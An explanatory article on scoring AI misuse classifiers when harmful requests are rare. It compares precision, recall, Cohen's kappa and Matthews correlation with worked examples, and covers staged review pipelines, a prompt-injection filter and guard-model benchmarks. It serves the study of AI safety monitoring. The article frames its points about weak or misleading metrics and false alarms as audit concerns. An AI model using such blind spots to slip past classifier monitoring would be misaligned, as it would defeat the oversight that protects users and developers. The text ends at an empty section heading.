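# Precision, kappa and Matthews correlation as measures of AI misuse classifiers when harmful requests are rare

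## How a misuse classifier's errors are counted

A misuse classifier is a model that labels a request to an AI system, the system's output, or a whole conversation as harmful or benign, so that the developer can block or review it. Developers of large language models run these classifiers on live traffic to find requests such as those for help with malware or biological weapons. Nearly all of that traffic is benign, which makes it hard to sum up a classifier's quality in one number. A classifier can label 99.9% of requests correctly while more than nine in ten of its alarms are false. Measures for such situations include precision, Cohen's kappa and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), and the same classifier can look much better by one measure than by another. An auditor, meaning anyone inside or outside the company who judges whether the safeguards work, must decide which of them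 to ask for.

### What follows a flag

A flag can have mild or severe consequences. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company may respond to a flag by adding instructions that steer the model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, by stopping the answer. It also investigates patterns of violations with the help of human reviewers, and can warn a user or close the account. The classifiers described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) can interrupt an answer while the model is producing it. OpenAI accepts that its cyber safeguards inconvenience benign users, and lets them retry a prompt on a less capable model.

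Often a flag only sends the case to a second, better classifier. Running a large model over every exchange takes a lot of computing, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts with a classifier that needs very little, because it reads internal activations that the main model computes anyway. In a month-long trial on Anthropic's production traffic, this first stage escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system marked 0.05% for refusal. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little extra computing, while one at the second stage denies a user an answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with two cut-offs, tested at Google DeepMind, in which the first classifier decides cases with very low or very high scores and a language model decides the rest.

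An auditor of any of these systems wants to know how much harm gets through, how many innocent people the classifier flags, and how much work or computing those flags create. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark of 33 systems for supervising language models, scores each on its detection rate, false positive rate, delay and price. Outsiders can run such tests only on systems they can access. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) had no access to the main AI companies' in-house monitors, so they left them out of *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*. For those monitors, an auditor may depend on figures from the developer, so the choice of figures matters a good deal.

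### The four counts

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, and 100 of them are harmful. The classifier flags 95 of those 100. It also flags one in every thousand of the benign requests. Every request then falls into one of four boxes:

| | Harmful request | Benign request |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 true positives (TP) | about 1,000 false positives (FP) |
| Not flagged | 5 false negatives (FN) | about 998,900 true negatives (TN) |

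True positives are hits, false negatives are misses, and false positives are false alarms.

The figure of one harmful request in 10,000 is invented but realistic for a single kind of harm. OpenAI replayed past conversations using its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns would break its harassment policy. This estimate counts the model's answers rather than users' requests, so it is only a guide to the order of magnitude. In computer security, where people have worked on rare events for much longer, ratios of 1 to 10,000 are common, according to *Machine Learning in Cyber-Security* (2018).

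All the usual measures are ratios of these four counts. With N for the total number of requests:

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, π | (TP + FN) / N | 0.01% |
| Flag rate, q | (TP + FP) / N | 0.11% |
| Precision, P | TP / (TP + FP) | 8.7% |
| Recall, r | TP / (TP + FN) | 95% |
| False positive rate, f | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.1% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / N | 99.9% |
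| F1 | 2Pr / (P + r) | 0.16 |

Prevalence is the share of all requests that are harmful, and it does not depend on the classifier. The flag rate is the share of all requests that the classifier flags. A developer can calculate the flag rate from the logs alone, but every other measure in the table requires someone to determine which requests were harmful.

Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful. Recall, also called the detection rate or true positive rate, is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags. People easily confuse the two because both have the same numerator, which is the 95 hits in the example. Precision divides the hits by the roughly 1,095 flags, while recall divides them by the 100 harmful requests. The false positive rate is the share of benign requests, the vast majority of all requests, that the classifier flags. It is easy to mistake for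 the share of flags that are false, which is 91% in the example.

Accuracy is the share of all requests that the classifier labels correctly, and it is close to useless for rare harms. A rule that never flags anything lets every harmful request through, but it labels all 999,900 benign requests correctly, so its accuracy is 99.99%, higher than the classifier's 99.90%. It makes 100 errors, compared with about 1,005 for the classifier. The same problem arises when harmful requests are less rare. In the data for *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), a comparison of safety classifiers, 3.7% of the prompt-and-response pairs were harmful, so a rule that never flags would have had an accuracy of 96.3%. For this reason, the researchers gave F1 for the harmful class more weight than accuracy.

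F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays near the lower of the two. With precision of 8.7% and recall of 95%, F1 is about 0.16, whereas the ordinary average of the two is about 0.52. F1 leaves out true negatives, so the 998,900 benign requests that the classifier correctly did not flag have no effect on the score.

These figures all describe the classifier at one setting. Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which a request is flagged. Lowering the threshold turns some misses into hits and some true negatives into false alarms, so recall and the false positive rate rise together. Either rate is of little use without the other, because flagging every request gives a recall of 100%.

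### Why most of the flags are wrong

A false positive rate of 0.1% sounds excellent, and a precision of 8.7% sounds terrible. They describe the same classifier. The link between them is Bayes' theorem, the rule for turning "how likely is a flag, given harm" into "how likely is harm, given a flag":

P = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The denominator is the flag rate, split into flags on harmful requests and flags on benign ones. The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds. Before classification, the odds that a request is harmful are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by r/f, which is 0.95/0.001, or 950. That is strong evidence by most standards, but the odds that a flagged request is harmful are still only about 1 to 10.5.

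Overlooking the starting odds is called the base-rate fallacy, "base rate" being another name for prevalence. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the classic application of the idea to computer systems. It begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. The paper then considers a small computer network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. A detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, the share of real alarms falls only to 58%. If it catches every intrusion but has a false alarm rate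 of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms are real, and Axelsson thought nobody would then care when the alarm went off.

He concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. The same applies to a misuse classifier. In the million-request example, raising recall from 95% to 100% lifts precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while halving the false positive rate instead lifts it to 16%. For half the flags to be right, the classifier could raise only one false alarm in about 10,500 benign requests.

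Axelsson admitted that his argument is weaker where it concerns the people who read the alarms. He knew of no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, so he borrowed from studies of power stations and paper mills. His worry also matters more for some uses of misuse classifiers than for others. A precision of 8.7% may be perfectly good if a flag only sends a case to a second model, which then receives 1,095 cases out of a million, including nearly all the harmful ones. The same precision would be unacceptable if a flag closed an account.

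The low base rate also makes a classifier look good on the requests it doesn't flag. Of the roughly 998,905 unflagged requests, 5 are harmful, or about 1 in 200,000. A developer could truthfully announce that 99.9995% of the requests its classifier lets through are harmless, but the figure would be 99.99% with no classifier at all.

The same gap between the two rates appears in real traffic. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) ran their own Polish safety classifiers and several competitors on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts from Polish users, and had people check every prompt that any classifier flagged. HerBERT-PL-Guard, an earlier Polish classifier, had a false positive rate of just 4.7%, but only 65 of its 206 flags were right, a precision of 32%. Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B had a false positive rate of 9.3% and a precision of 14%. The smaller Bielik Guard model had a false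 positive rate of 0.63% and a precision of 78%. Part of the difference between the classifiers comes from their definitions of harm, because the annotators judged each one by its own list of harmful categories.

Those prompts also included a much larger share of harmful content than the traffic in the example. At least 2% were harmful by Bielik Guard's standard, which counts vulgar language. If the same classifier, with the same 0.63% false positive rate, screened a million requests of which 100 were harmful, it would raise about 6,300 false alarms. Its precision would be below 2% even if it caught all 100.

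### Enriched test sets

Rarity also makes recall hard to measure. A random sample of 10,000 requests from the example's traffic would contain one harmful request on average, which is too few to estimate recall. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested classifiers for bioweapons requests on about 6,500 harmful examples. To collect that many by random sampling at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, they would have had to label about 65 million requests. Instead, they generated about 4,000 by disguising a fixed set of dangerous questions in various ways, and took the other 2,500 from people who had been trying to break an earlier safeguard. They also assumed that harmful inputs make up a negligible fraction of real traffic.

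The result is an enriched test set, in which harmful cases are far more common than in real traffic. Enrichment is legitimate because without it an evaluator would spend nearly all the labelling effort on harmless requests, such as those for recipes or spreadsheet help, and learn almost nothing about the harmful requests the classifier misses.

Evaluators often choose difficult benign cases as well. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues included many harmless prompts that look dangerous, and expected a much higher false positive rate on their harmless set than on ordinary users' prompts. Kramár and colleagues measured false alarms on several benign sets, including random long-context traffic and "hard negatives" (harmless prompts that resemble attacks), and measured misses on separate sets of attacks.

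Precision, accuracy and F1 scores from an enriched test set can mislead as forecasts for real traffic because they depend on the mix of harmful and benign cases. On a test set that was half harmful, the classifier with a precision of 8.7% would have a precision of 99.9%. Recall is calculated only from harmful cases and the false positive rate only from benign ones, so changing the mix affects neither, provided the cases of each kind are typical.

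Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested HerBERT-PL-Guard on a set that was 43.7% harmful. It had an F1 of 0.816 and a false positive rate of 7.0%, which imply a precision of about 89%. On the random prompts that Wróbel and colleagues used, its false positive rate was lower, at 4.7%, but its precision was 32%. Górski and colleagues note that each result is correct for its own traffic, and that a ranking of classifiers on one set does not carry over to the other. They also report that on another of their benchmarks, where 97% of the prompts concern crime, a rule that labels every prompt "crime" scores an F1 of 0.910 when the counts for all categories are pooled.

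*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for rare events, but MCC when the test set contains too many of the rare cases. In either case, it advises researchers to relate false positives to the base rate so that readers can see the workload. Each part of this advice has developed into a separate position on what an audit should report when harmful requests are this rare. Some would replace precision with a chance-corrected measure, kappa or MCC, on which random flagging scores zero. Others would keep precision, because it describes the flags that somebody has to deal with, but insist on reporting recall beside it. A third group would have auditors report the two error rates, with a weight for how serious each kind of error is, and let readers work out the rest for their own traffic. A smaller question, whichever position is right, is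 whether to print next to the score what a rule that flags at random would have achieved.

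## The case for chance-corrected measures

In the million-request example, a rule that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate. A chance-corrected measure is meant to give such a rule no credit. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (Beddar-Wiesing, Moallemy-Oureh and colleagues, 2025) describes such a measure as explicitly deducting the performance that chance alone would produce. Cohen's kappa and MCC both do this, in slightly different ways.

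### Kappa as agreement beyond chance

Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to measure how far two observers agree when they sort the same people into categories. To apply it to a misuse classifier, an evaluator treats the classifier as one observer and the true labels as the other. Suppose 10 out of 100 requests are harmful and the classifier flags 20:

| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
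| Flagged | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The flags match the labels on 8 + 78 = 86 requests, so the observed agreement, which is the same as accuracy, is 0.86.

The next step is to calculate how often the flags and labels would agree if they were independent. The classifier flags 20% of requests, and 10% are harmful, so under independence 2% of requests would be both flagged and harmful (20% of 10%), and 72% would be both unflagged and benign (80% of 90%). A rule that flagged one request in five at random would therefore have an expected agreement of 0.74, compared with the classifier's 0.86.

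Kappa is the agreement above that level, as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.46

A perfect classifier scores 1, and a classifier that does worse than chance scores below 0. Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more informative than Cohen's kappa*, also give the formula in counts:

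κ = 2(TP·TN − FP·FN) / [(TP + FP)(FP + TN) + (TP + FN)(FN + TN)]

For the small table this is 2(8·78 − 12·2) / (20·90 + 10·80), or 1,200/2,600, which is again 0.46.

### MCC as a correlation

MCC comes from biochemistry, where Brian Matthews used it in 1975 to score predictions of protein structure. It is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two variables, one equal to 1 for flagged requests and 0 for unflagged ones, and the other equal to 1 for harmful requests and 0 for benign ones.

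A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. Here the covariance is the share of requests that are both flagged and harmful, minus the share expected under independence: 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06. The standard deviation of a yes/no variable that is "yes" with frequency p is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.4 for the flags and 0.3 for the labels. So MCC is 0.06 / (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.50. In counts:

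MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

For the small table this is 600 / √(20·10·90·80), or 600/1,200.

Both formulas have TP·TN − FP·FN on top, and this is why a rule that ignores the content of requests scores 0 on both. Suppose a rule flags a share q of all requests at random. On average it flags the same share of harmful requests as of benign ones, so with N requests and prevalence π the counts are:

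- TP = qπN
- FP = q(1 − π)N
- FN = (1 − q)πN
- TN = (1 − q)(1 − π)N

If a classifier flags requests at random, the expected counts make TP·TN and FP·FN both equal to q(1 − q)π(1 − π)N², so their difference is zero whatever the flag rate q or the prevalence π. In the small table, flagging 20 requests at random would give 2 hits, 18 false alarms, 8 misses and 72 true negatives on average, and 2·72 equals 18·8. A single random run can score slightly above or below zero by chance.

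If the classifier flags nothing, kappa is 0 by its formula, but MCC becomes 0/0. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, replace the empty cells of the confusion matrix with a tiny number and let it shrink toward 0. MCC then tends to 0, so they set it to 0, both for this classifier and for one that flags everything. They make an exception when every case falls into one cell, and set MCC to 1 if all those cases are classified correctly.

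That exception could easily mislead an auditor. When one request in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no harmful requests. On such a sample, a rule that never flags anything would get a perfect MCC.

### Informedness and markedness

The computer scientist David Powers broke MCC into two parts that are easier to interpret. The first, informedness, is recall minus the false positive rate. It is identical to Youden's J, a measure from 1950, and measures how much more likely the classifier is to flag a harmful request than a benign one. In the small table it is 8/10 − 12/90, or 0.67.

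Markedness is precision minus the share of unflagged requests that are harmful, so it measures how much more likely a flagged request is to be harmful than an unflagged one. In the small table it is 8/20 − 2/80, or 0.375.

MCC is the geometric mean of the two, meaning the square root of their product: √(0.67 × 0.375) = 0.50. (If both are negative, MCC is negative too.) Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, credit this result to Powers and add a formula that links MCC to informedness directly:

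MCC = informedness × √[π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))]

Most misuse classifiers flag more requests than there are harmful ones, but fewer than half of all requests. A classifier that does this has an MCC below its informedness. In the million-request example, informedness is 0.95, markedness is 0.087 and MCC is 0.29.

### Chicco and Jurman's argument

Davide Chicco and Giuseppe Jurman, who work on biomedical data, have argued for MCC in a series of papers since 2020. Their central claim is that, among the measures they compare, only a high MCC guarantees that four rates are all high: recall, precision, the share of benign cases left unflagged, and the share of unflagged cases that are benign. A high F1 guarantees that two of these are high, and a high informedness guarantees three.

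They support the claim with small invented tables. Four of them are below, with the missing accuracy and F1 figures worked out from the counts:

| Case | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 of 100 are positive (2020) | 90 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.03 |
| 94 of 100 are positive (2025) | 90 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.135 |
| 11 of 100 are positive (2020) | 2 | 9 | 1 | 88 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
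| 101 of 100,001 are positive (2021) | 100 | 1 | 5,000 | 94,900 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.136 |

The example in the top row is the best known. The classifier labels 99 of 100 people as sick, including all nine healthy people, yet its F1 is 0.95. The lack of true negatives does not affect F1 but lowers MCC to about zero. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a 2026 review, repeats this example to argue that MCC is the most robust measure for imbalanced data.

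However, that case has the opposite imbalance to misuse traffic. When positives are rare, as in the third row, F1 and MCC are both low and only accuracy is high. The argument against F1 is therefore strongest for enriched test sets in which most cases are harmful, such as Górski and colleagues' crime benchmark.

*The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (Chicco and Jurman, 2023) examines the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which summarises recall and the false positive rate over all possible thresholds. One of its examples is a classifier for the records of hepatitis C patients, which had an AUC of 0.78. That looks respectable, but the classifier's precision was close to zero and its MCC was 0.135.

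The most recent round began in December 2025, when Chicco and Jurman criticised a tutorial for teaching students to use accuracy and F1 (*Comment on "Using genomic data and machine learning to predict antibiotic resistance"*, 2025). They imagined a classifier that always answers "positive" when given nine positive cases and one negative case. Its accuracy is 0.900 and its F1 is 0.947. They left its MCC undefined, rather than setting it to 0 as they had in 2020, and argued that the undefined value would alert a researcher to the problem.

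Moctezuma Tan, Orcales and Pennings (2026), who wrote the tutorial, replied in *Response to comment on "Using genomic data and machine learning"*. They would rather have students think about what a model is for than prescribe a single best measure. If missing a resistant strain could kill patients, recall matters most. They also pointed out that MCC is not the only measure that can reveal when F1 is misleadingly high. One of the comment's examples has 3 true positives, 1 false negative, 1 false positive and no true negatives. F1 is 0.75 and MCC is −0.25, but macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, is 0.375. Macro-F1 would not help much with misuse traffic, where a rule that never flags anything scores about 0.5.

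### Their own conditions

Chicco and Jurman recommend MCC when positive and negative cases matter equally. If positives matter more, they accept that F1 or the Fowlkes–Mallows index (the geometric mean of precision and recall) may be more suitable, but they would still report MCC as well.

Misuse classifiers probably cannot meet this condition, because letting through a request for help with a biological weapon is much worse than delaying someone's chemistry homework. MCC does not weight every error equally, but it derives the weights from the counts rather than from anyone's judgment of the harm. In the million-request example, catching one more harmful request raises MCC by about as much as removing 22 false alarms. A developer might accept thousands of false alarms to stop one bioweapons request, but hardly any to stop one insult.

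Chicco and colleagues also list three situations, all common in audits, in which informedness can be the better choice. One is a test set with an unrepresentative share of positives, as every enriched test set has. Another is a comparison of classifiers tested on different datasets. In their example, classifier A has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 30%, and classifier B has 80% and 20%, so B is better on both. But A's test set was half positive and B's was 5% positive, so A has an MCC of 0.4 and B has only 0.3.

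The remaining situation is judging how close a classifier is to random guessing. In one example, students copy a quarter, a half or three quarters of the answers to a yes/no exam and guess the rest. Informedness always equals the share they copied. MCC can differ from that share when the students answer "yes" more or less often than "yes" is correct.

This last point makes MCC scores hard to interpret. In the 2025 comment, Chicco and Jurman describe an MCC of 0.135 as "a result similar to random chance". The classifier in the bottom row of the table has almost the same MCC, 0.136, but it catches 100 of 101 positive cases with a false positive rate of 5%, and its informedness is 0.94. Chicco and colleagues warn against treating that classifier as a random guesser. So a score of exactly 0 has a clear meaning, but a score slightly above 0 could come from a nearly useless classifier or from a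 good one used where harmful requests are very rare.

### A test on rare cyberattacks

Thiyagarajan and Williams (2025), in *Evaluating MCC for Low-Frequency Cyberattack Detection in Imbalanced Intrusion Detection Data*, compared accuracy with MCC in a setting closer to misuse detection. They used three subsets of CICIDS2017, a collection of network traffic recorded over five days that included staged attacks:

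| Subset | Attacks | Benign cases | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | 11 | 50,000 | 0.022% |
| Infiltration | 36 | 20,000 | 0.18% |
| Web attacks | 2,180 | 20,000 | 9.8% |

They ran standard classifiers from WEKA, a machine learning toolkit. These included baseline models, such as logistic regression, naive Bayes, decision trees and random forests, and methods that combine or adjust other models, such as AdaBoost and bagging. They tested each one with ten-fold cross-validation, in which the model trains on nine tenths of the data and is tested on the remaining tenth, ten times, with a different tenth used for testing each time.

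The infiltration results show the problem with accuracy most clearly. Several classifiers detected none of the 36 attacks, yet had an accuracy of about 99.8%. Their MCC was 0. A classifier called DecisionTable detected all 36, with an accuracy of 99.995% and an MCC of 0.986. Accuracy puts them in the right order, but separates them by less than 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy and MCC agreed more closely on the web attacks, which were much more common, and many classifiers had an accuracy above 99% and an MCC of 0.97 to 0.99.

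The study's results are good evidence against using accuracy for rare events, which hardly anyone defends. They don't show that MCC is better than precision and recall, because the study doesn't report precision or F1. A recall of 0 out of 36 would have shown just as well that the classifiers had failed.

The study's ranking of classifiers is also fragile because there were so few attacks. FilteredClassifier came first with an average MCC of 0.955 over the three subsets, and ClassificationViaRegression came second with 0.949. The latter scored 0.909 on Heartbleed, which is what one miss and one false alarm would give. Without that one false alarm in about 50,000 cases, it would have come first. An auditor who measures MCC on only a few harmful requests will have the same problem.

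### Kappa or MCC?

Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, show that kappa and MCC are different averages of the same two quantities. These are the proportions of the misses and false alarms expected by chance that the classifier avoids. In the small table, a classifier that flagged 20 of the 100 requests at random would make 8 misses and 18 false alarms on average. The actual classifier makes 2 misses and 12 false alarms, so it avoids 75% of the misses and 33% of the false alarms. MCC is the geometric mean of 0.75 and 0.33, which is 0.50. Kappa is their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower value, at 0.46.

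It follows that kappa is never higher than MCC for a classifier that does better than chance. The two are equal when there are as many misses as false alarms. If the classifier makes only one kind of error, the gap is largest, at about 0.13, when MCC is around 0.3. The million-request classifier is close to that point. It has 5 misses and about 1,000 false alarms, which give an MCC of 0.29 and a kappa of 0.16.

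Delgado and Tibau mainly object that kappa can rise while a classifier gets worse. For a classifier with one true positive, one false positive and one true negative, increasing the number of misses from 3 to 99 lowers MCC from −0.25 to −0.49, as it should, but raises kappa from −0.20 to −0.02. They conclude that nobody should use kappa to compare classifiers.

Delgado and Tibau's mathematics is right, but it has little bearing on misuse audits. In all their worked cases where kappa and Matthews correlation move in opposite directions, both scores are below zero. This means the classifier is worse than random, and its owner could improve it by reversing every flag. An auditor is unlikely to have to choose between two such classifiers.

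Chicco and colleagues also recount an older complaint about kappa, that when two classifiers have the same accuracy, the one whose flag rate is closer to the true prevalence can have the lower kappa. Suppose a second classifier, given the 100 requests in the small table, flags only 10 of them and is correct on 3. Like the first, it agrees with the labels on 86 requests, but its kappa is 0.22 instead of 0.46. The lower kappa seems fair, since the second classifier catches 3 harmful requests instead of 8. Its MCC is also 0.22, so the complaint is no reason to prefer MCC.

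A better reason appears when two useful classifiers make different trade-offs. Imagine 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful:

| Classifier | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | MCC | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 360 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

A has the higher MCC and B has the higher kappa. Kappa is more sensitive to the kind of error the classifier handles worse, which for a misuse classifier is usually false alarms. If a flag only sends the request to a second model, most auditors would want A, because it misses 10 harmful requests and B misses 60, so MCC gives the more sensible ranking. If a flag closes an account, kappa may give the better one. The choice of measure therefore depends on what happens after a flag, which neither formula includes.

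### What an auditor would gain

The best argument for using kappa or MCC in an audit is that either one makes it harder for a developer to present a weak classifier as a good one. Developers often test their own classifiers, and they have several innocent-looking choices about what to report. A classifier that flags everything has a recall of 100%, and on a test set that is half harmful its F1 is 0.67, but its kappa and MCC are 0. A classifier that flags nothing also scores 0 on both measures, as long as the test set contains some harmful cases.

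A developer can also choose which class to treat as positive. In the million-request example, F1 is 0.16 if harmful requests are the positive class and 0.9995 if benign requests are. Both figures are correct, so a developer could truthfully report only the second. Kappa and MCC stay the same when the classes are swapped, because both use all four counts symmetrically. True negatives, however, have very little influence on either score when harmful requests are this rare.

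A single number is also convenient for ranking many classifiers or setting a minimum standard, but it leaves out much of what an auditor needs to know. Chicco and Jurman acknowledge that MCC can show that a classifier has failed without showing why, and advise researchers to report the four underlying rates as well. In the million-request example, a classifier that caught only 10 of the 100 harmful requests and raised two false alarms would have about the same MCC as the one that catches 95 and raises about 1,000.

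## The case for keeping precision alongside recall

Those two classifiers have about the same MCC but would give a safety team very different workloads, since one flags 12 requests per million and the other flags 1,095. Precision and recall show the difference. The cautious classifier has 83% precision and 10% recall, while the other has 8.7% precision and 95% recall. People who want to keep precision focus on what happens after a flag, when a reviewer reads the conversation, or software blocks an answer or closes an account. Precision is the share of those actions that respond to real misuse.

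### Reviewers' hours and users' accounts

If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, an invented but modest figure, the 1,095 flags take about 91 hours, 83 of them spent on harmless requests. Reviewers must open 11.5 flags (one divided by precision) to find one harmful request, so each find takes nearly an hour. If the million requests all arrive in one day, the developer needs 11 or 12 full-time reviewers.

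If software closed flagged accounts without review and every request came from a different user, these figures would mean banning about 1,000 innocent users to stop 95 guilty ones. In practice, the number of innocent users banned could be smaller, because one toxicology student may set off several false alarms.

A false positive rate gives much less sense of this scale. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, a rate of 1% means one false alarm in 100 benign actions but 10,000 in a million, and the number of false alarms determines whether the reviewers' queue stays usable. Too many false alarms can also make reviewers careless. *ScopeJudge* (2026), a test of models that approve or stop an AI hacking agent's actions, calls this risk "approval fatigue".

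Precision falls as harmful requests become rarer, and its supporters count this as a merit. Suppose only 10 of the million requests are harmful instead of 100. Recall and the false positive rate stay the same, but the classifier now catches 9 or 10 harmful requests and still raises 1,000 false alarms. Precision drops to 0.9%, and reviewers spend almost nine hours for each harmful request they find. The classifier is no worse than before, but it is much less worthwhile to use, and a measure of the reviewers' work should show that. This is a convincing defence of precision for auditing a running service, but it doesn't help someone compare two classifiers that different people tested on different data.

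Precision also doesn't measure how many flags reviewers have to check. A precision of 8.7% could describe 1,095 flags or 109,500. The total workload depends on the flag rate, so an auditor who cares about reviewers' time should ask for both precision and the flag rate.

### Adding a second stage of review

A developer can raise precision without changing the classifier by having another model check its flags before a person sees them. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), gives the arithmetic. If the two stages err independently, their combined recall is the product of their individual recalls, and the same is true of their false positive rates. In the survey's example, 5% of cases are real. A scorer with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% has a precision of 14%. Adding a judge with a recall of 85%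 and a false positive rate of 10% raises precision to 57% but lowers recall to 76.5%.

In the million-request example, a checking model that kept 90% of the hits and 5% of the false alarms would leave about 86 hits and 50 false alarms. Precision would rise from 8.7% to 63%, and human review would take 11 hours instead of 91, but about 14 harmful requests would get through instead of 5.

The weak point is the assumption that the two stages make independent errors. Benign requests that a classifier wrongly flags tend to look dangerous, such as a student's question about how nerve agents work, and the checking model may well flag them too. If it confirmed half of the false alarms instead of 5%, precision would reach only 15%. The survey recommends making the stages differ in something that matters, such as the model provider or the kind of evidence, because two prompts to the same model amount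 to "one detector with extra latency".

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, tested their filter, CASCADE, with and without a small language model that checked some of the unclear cases. The filter is meant to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI system will read. It can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person. The test used 5,000 samples, about 70% of which were attacks. Without the language model, the filter referred 68.5% of the samples to a person, and its blocks had a precision of only 54.9%, meaning that share of them were correct. With the model, referrals fell to 38.6% of samples and the precision of the blocks rose to 95.3%.

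The checking model raised precision, but it also roughly tripled the number of wrongful blocks. Without it, the filter blocked only about 51 samples, 23 of them benign. The checking model turned another 1,492 referrals into blocks, and the published percentages imply that about 50 of those were benign too. Precision rose because correct blocks grew much faster than wrongful ones. An auditor who worries about innocent users needs the count of wrongful blocks as well as precision.

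The checking model in this test could not clear a flagged case. If it could, it would have removed 57 false alarms and let through 33 more attacks, counting both blocks and referrals as flags. The 57 are about a third of the filter's false alarms, while the 33 are about 1% of the attacks it caught. The trade seems poor in raw counts because the test set is full of attacks. At the same rates, a checking model in the million-request example would remove about 320 false alarms and lose one hit.

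### What published comparisons report

Most published comparisons of misuse classifiers, also called guardrails or guard models, report F1 first, which combines precision with recall. The leaderboard of GuardBench, a collection of 40 safety datasets, ranks classifiers by their average F1 on prompts in five languages and on English conversations. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, made in partnership with NVIDIA, also starts with average F1, then shows recall and specificity, the share of safe content that the classifier does not flag.

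In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) compared a classifier they had trained for Taiwanese users with five others. They ranked the classifiers by F1 but also reported false positive rates, because false alarms in their deployments had annoyed users and raised maintenance costs. In the ICLR workshop paper *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) argued for recall instead, because they considered missing harmful content worse than flagging safe content. Mariaccia and colleagues take a similar view of the two errors, but half of their score comes from the false positive rate.

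| Comparison | Ranks classifiers by | Share of cases that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| GuardBench | Average F1 over six sets | Not listed on the leaderboard |
| Artificial Analysis | Average F1 over three sets | About 7% in ToxicChat, 44% in XSTest |
| Chu and colleagues | F1 | 20% |
| Harsh and colleagues | Recall | 54.7% |
| Mariaccia and colleagues | Detection rates (half) and false positive rate (half) | Equal numbers of harmful and benign direct prompts |

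None of the listed shares of harmful requests is close to 1 in 10,000, and F1 depends heavily on the share. A classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% would have an F1 of about 0.70 on a set of real user prompts like ToxicChat and 0.92 on a hand-written set like XSTest. In traffic with one harmful request in 10,000, its F1 would be below 0.004. An average of F1 over sets with different shares therefore depends on the make-up of the sets as well as the quality of the classifier.

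A ranking by recall ignores false positives. Qwen Guard had the highest recall of the 14 classifiers that Harsh and colleagues tested, at 84%, but it also flagged 46% of the safe items. Some of those items may be mislabeled, since all the safe items come from a dataset whose labels are based on an automatic toxicity scorer. Still, a classifier that flagged 46% of benign traffic would produce about 460,000 false positives in the million-request example. Nemotron Safety would have come first by F1, and Qwen Guard would have come fifth by MCC. A rule that flags everything would have topped the recall ranking with 100%. It would also have had a higher F1 than eight of the 14 classifiers, because more than half of the test set was harmful.

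Some recent papers give more complete figures. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports F1 in its main results and precision, recall, false positive rate and false negative rate (the share of harmful cases the classifier misses) in an appendix. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that covers AI models' reasoning as well as their answers, reports F1 and both error rates in the main text and precision and recall in an appendix. Readers can use these figures to work out how the classifier would perform at another prevalence.

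### Misses and easy cases

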